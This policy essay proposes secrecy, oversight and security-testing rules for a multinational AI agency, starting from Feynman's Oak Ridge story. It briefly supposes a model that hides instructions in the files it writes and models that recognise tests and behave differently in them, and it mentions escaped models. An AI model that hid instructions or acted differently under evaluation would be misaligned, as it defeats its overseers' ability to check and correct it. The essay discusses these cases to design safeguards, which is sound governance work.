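During the Second World War, need-to-know rules nearly led to a fatal accident at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. If enough uranium-235 sits close together, neutrons from each splitting atom split others, and the chain reaction can release enough radiation to kill everyone nearby. Water slows the neutrons, so far less uranium is needed for a chain reaction when water is present.

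Feynman writes in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Army wanted to keep information from leaving Los Alamos. Most people at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know what the uranium was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè got in only because the plant kept measuring its uranium wrongly. He saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. Army officers knew how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, but they didn't know that perhaps a hundredth of that amount would be dangerous in water.

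Los Alamos calculated safe limits and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain them. He found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed the boxes of uranium in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos wouldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant.

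The danger was mostly in the future, because Oak Ridge had only tiny amounts of purified uranium when Segrè visited. Feynman tells the story for laughs, but a biography from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped the plant's engineers work out safe storage. Secrecy wasn't the only cause. Designers also had to work without guidance on safe amounts because the experiments had to wait for the material, according to a history reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), a Los Alamos training manual. But Los Alamos already had useful theory, and the Army's rules kept it from the people stacking the boxes.

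An AI agency could easily repeat this. Its testers might discover that a model hides instructions in the files it writes, while the computing team, in another compartment, copies those files to shared storage every night. The agency should therefore require each compartment to list the dangers its work creates for other people, and send each warning to everyone who could set the danger off. The warning should explain enough of the reason for staff to handle unforeseen cases. A few more people will then know something sensitive, but a warning usually reveals much less than a training recipe.

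Explaining the purpose of the work can also make people better at it. Feynman's computing staff at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months before anyone told them what the numbers meant, and nine in three months after he got permission to tell them. He gives all the credit to the explanation, but they had also just got a new supervisor and learned to run several problems at once.

### Safety claims that outsiders can't check

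A secret laboratory asks the public to believe that its models are safe without seeing the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues think this is already normal for AI companies, and that the tests behind the most consequential claims tend to be the hardest to repeat. Companies often publish the test questions behind an ordinary benchmark result, but rarely the test protocol behind a claim that a model gives no meaningful help with weapons. They use Mythos Preview as an example because Anthropic was unusually open about it. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes evaluated the model independently, yet outsiders still couldn't reproduce the main safety findings.

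A joint agency would start from a worse position than Anthropic, so it should go beyond confidential reviews of single claims and let in independent scientists with clearances. These scientists should keep their university or institute jobs, and their pay shouldn't depend on the agency. They also need to run their own tests, because a reviewer who only reads the agency's results won't notice a test that nobody ran. Independent testing matters more as models learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, because such a model could fool an honest laboratory.

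The scientists should publish a short verdict, including any dissent. The agency could remove secrets from it but not change the conclusion. Everyone else would still have to trust the scientists without being able to check their work, which falls short of the usual scientific standard but is much better than having to trust the agency.

### Power in the hands of a few officials

OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security work with governments that powerful AI in any government's hands "risks concentrating power". Secrecy increases that risk. An official who wants to spy on political opponents normally needs analysts and programmers to cooperate, and some of them will refuse or tell others. With a capable enough model, the official might need only access to it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, lists an attempted power grab by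 insiders among the crises a government-run project should plan for, but says little else about the subject.

Joint ownership is a partial safeguard, because the members would share the key to the stored weights. But the host could still misuse a model running on its territory, and all nine governments might agree to hide something from their voters. The agency therefore needs people who can see its secrets and don't work for the ministers in charge.

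One check on secrecy should be an inspector who answers to all the members. American inspectors general are a good model because they can read their departments' records, demand documents and take complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets the report within 60 days, minus the parts that would endanger national security. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector for an AGI project, since ordinary government auditors don't know enough about AI.

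In a joint agency, the inspector should serve one fixed term, come from a country other than the host, and send every report to all members on the same day. No single member should be able to dismiss the inspector or cut the office's budget. Because an inspector who can open any compartment could leak as much as the best-placed spy, the office should be small and follow the strictest staff rules.

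Parliaments should oversee the ministers. Each member's parliament could have a small committee of security-cleared legislators with the right to question the inspector and their own country's representative on the board. These committees should also meet one another, because otherwise a minister could blame every unpopular decision on the other eight governments. Keeping legislators informed also helps the agency, because they are then less likely to end an agreement unknowingly, as Congress did in 1946.

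Few legislators could understand a model's activity logs without help. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced $5 million in training, technical support and credits for democratic oversight bodies. The company also plans to test tools that show authorised reviewers the inputs and outputs of an AI-assisted government decision and which software the AI used. The agency should keep such records from its first day. OpenAI's $5 million is a small sum, though, and overseers shouldn't rely on tools from a company they may have to investigate.

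Staff will often notice misuse before inspectors do. In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatory governments promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. They also promised that whistleblowers wouldn't have to fear legal or professional retaliation. Some likely members haven't signed, so the agency's treaty would need to include similar promises.

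American law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks would be difficult to prove for AI. A better test is whether the person reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The treaty should also say that a report to the inspector or to any member's oversight committee is never a leak, even if it contains secrets. Otherwise a Dutch engineer might break Canadian secrecy law by reporting a concern to the inspector.

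Hastings-Woodhouse would also let someone else argue the complainant's case to keep them anonymous. That works less well in a compartment of six people, where everyone will guess who complained.

### Countries that carry the risk from outside

An escaped or stolen model could do as much damage in non-member countries as in member countries. Non-members would have no vote on how much risk to take and might not even know that a risk existed. The Paris signatories recognise the value of timely information about serious incidents, but they do not commit to a new mechanism for sharing it, only to exploring whether one would help.

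The agency's treaty should create a duty to warn. It could require a warning within 24 hours if someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, if a model escapes containment, or if attackers are using a flaw the agency knows about. Members may have reasons to keep quiet about a theft or an escape, so the inspector or any single member should be able to send the warning without a vote.

Governments know how to send urgent messages quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system for critical intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time needed to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still holds drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes. An AI agency could hold similar drills with non-members, each of which would need someone on duty who knows what to do with the message.

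Published counts would help with slower dangers. The agency could report twice a year how many results it had released, shared with members and withheld, how many restrictions it had renewed, and how many security failures it had found at each level of seriousness. Such numbers can be harmless. For example, Gross cites figures showing that the US Patent Office issued 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, and nobody can reconstruct an invention from those totals. But the agency shouldn't break the counts down too finely, because people could learn where to look from a sudden rise in withheld virus research.

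None of these checks, including the warning system and the table of statistics, gives non-members a say. If non-members object that the members are secretly building a military advantage, only admitting them or signing a separate treaty with them would address the objection.

### Seven features from a plan for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed the seven safety features for a project that the US government would run alone, so each needs some change before several governments could share it.

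| Feature | What it involves | Change for a joint agency |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and when a listed ability appears | All members get the reports at the same time |
| Pause protocols | Any technician can stop a training run; longer stops need more senior approval | The treaty names who else can order a stop |
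| Board oversight | Technical experts can refuse a new training run or wider permissions for a model | The treaty gives them this power, and they don't take orders from their governments |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for gaps in safety practice; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Both teams can go straight to the inspector |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises | It also plans for a member leaving or the host seizing the site |
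| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with future AI treaties | Non-members can take part, including rivals |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how far they may speed up the work | The same limits apply at every site |

False alarms under the pause rule would waste little time. If each of 300 researchers wrongly stopped a run once every ten years, there would be 30 stops a year. At an hour each, they would take up 30 hours, or about 0.3% of the year, plus restart time. A spy could use the rule to disrupt work, but anyone who kept stopping runs for no good reason would soon attract attention. A stop longer than an hour would need approval from higher up, and the board would make the final decision.

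The board's checkpoints would slow the project much more. The technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to proceed at four points: before training, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to anything new. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the project should expect to pause. The rule is therefore useful only if governments are willing to lose time, and those that joined to win a race may prefer to change the rule.

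Separating the geopolitics office from the builders would help keep estimates of rivals' progress accurate, because people who want to build faster have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals are. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious.

The limit on automated research also affects secrecy. If AI researchers made the work go 30 times faster, people would need at least 30 times as many hours to oversee it at the same standard. The agency would then have to give security clearances to many more reviewers, which would weaken security, review less, which would weaken safety, or slow the AI researchers down, which would weaken neither.

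### Testing the security itself

The seven features include a plan for responding to theft of the weights, but no test of whether someone could steal them. The agency should keep trying to disprove its SL5 claim.

The most useful test would be a staged theft. The agency could put a file of random numbers, as large as a real model, inside a weight enclave and guard it as it would a real model. Testers would try to get it out, and the agency would record how much left the building and how long it took anyone to notice. To test whether ideas leak, the agency could plant a plausible but false training trick in one compartment and see whether it appeared in another compartment or in a member's ministry. Testers should also try simple methods, like ringing the help desk for a password or befriending researchers at a conference.

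Teams from two members, neither of them the host country, could jointly carry out the quarterly test attacks that Nevo recommends, and a private firm could carry out every third or fourth one. Each team should see only the part of the site it is attacking, so that no member learns every weakness. The inspector and one senior security officer should know the date of each test, so that a guard doesn't shoot a tester.

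A dishonest member could exploit a list of unrepaired weaknesses, so the full findings should go only to the inspector, the security chief and the engineers who do the repairs. Member governments should learn immediately how serious each problem is and when the agency must fix it, and get the details after a different team has confirmed the repair. Parliamentary committees and the public should see how many tests the agency ran, how many thefts succeeded and how many repairs are overdue. The security chief shouldn't be able to delay the release of those figures.

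A clean record in staged thefts is weaker evidence of security than it seems. At one staged theft a quarter, the agency would need five years to run twenty. If all twenty failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). After a hundred failures, the limit would fall to about 3%, so the agency should run many small tests as well as a few big ones. The results would still apply only to attackers about as good as the testers, and the leading states are unlikely to show their best methods to eight partners.

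### Signs of failure in either direction

The inspector could track the following measures. The thresholds are suggestions, and the agency should adjust them after a year or two of experience.

| Measure | Sign of leaks | Sign of needless secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Staged thefts | Any success, or slower detection than the year before | Guards stop so much ordinary work that staff ask for exemptions |
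| Reported security mistakes | None at all, or the same one again and again | Staff report one another for discussing public papers |
| Access to the top compartments | The list grows faster than the work | Only one person can check a critical result |
| Questions between compartments | Answers arrive in minutes and nobody reviews them | The typical answer takes more than a week |
| Withheld results | Copies turn up outside the approved systems | A fresh panel would release more than a quarter |
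| Appeals by authors | Senior reviewers often find dangers that the first reviewers missed | More than a third succeed, or nobody bothers to appeal |
| Expiry dates | Restrictions lapse before defenders have acted | Officials renew nearly all of them |
| Work by outsiders | A rival uses several unpublished methods within weeks | The agency still withholds what others have published |

The fresh panel would give the agency a proper estimate of what share of its secrets is unnecessary, which American officials have never had. The panel should review every withheld result, or a random sample if there are too many, without knowing what the first reviewers decided. With a sample of 100, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

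Excessive secrecy and leaks can happen together. If the agency marks everything secret, its staff will stop believing the labels and start sending files by whatever route is quickest. A slow official channel is therefore a reason to look for leaks. An accident or near miss should count as a failure of the secrecy rules if it happened because someone didn't know about a hazard, even if the hazard was purely technical.

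When a measure crosses its threshold, the inspector should have 30 days to find out why and tell every member. Managers shouldn't receive bonuses for good numbers, because the easiest way to report fewer security mistakes is to stop recording them.
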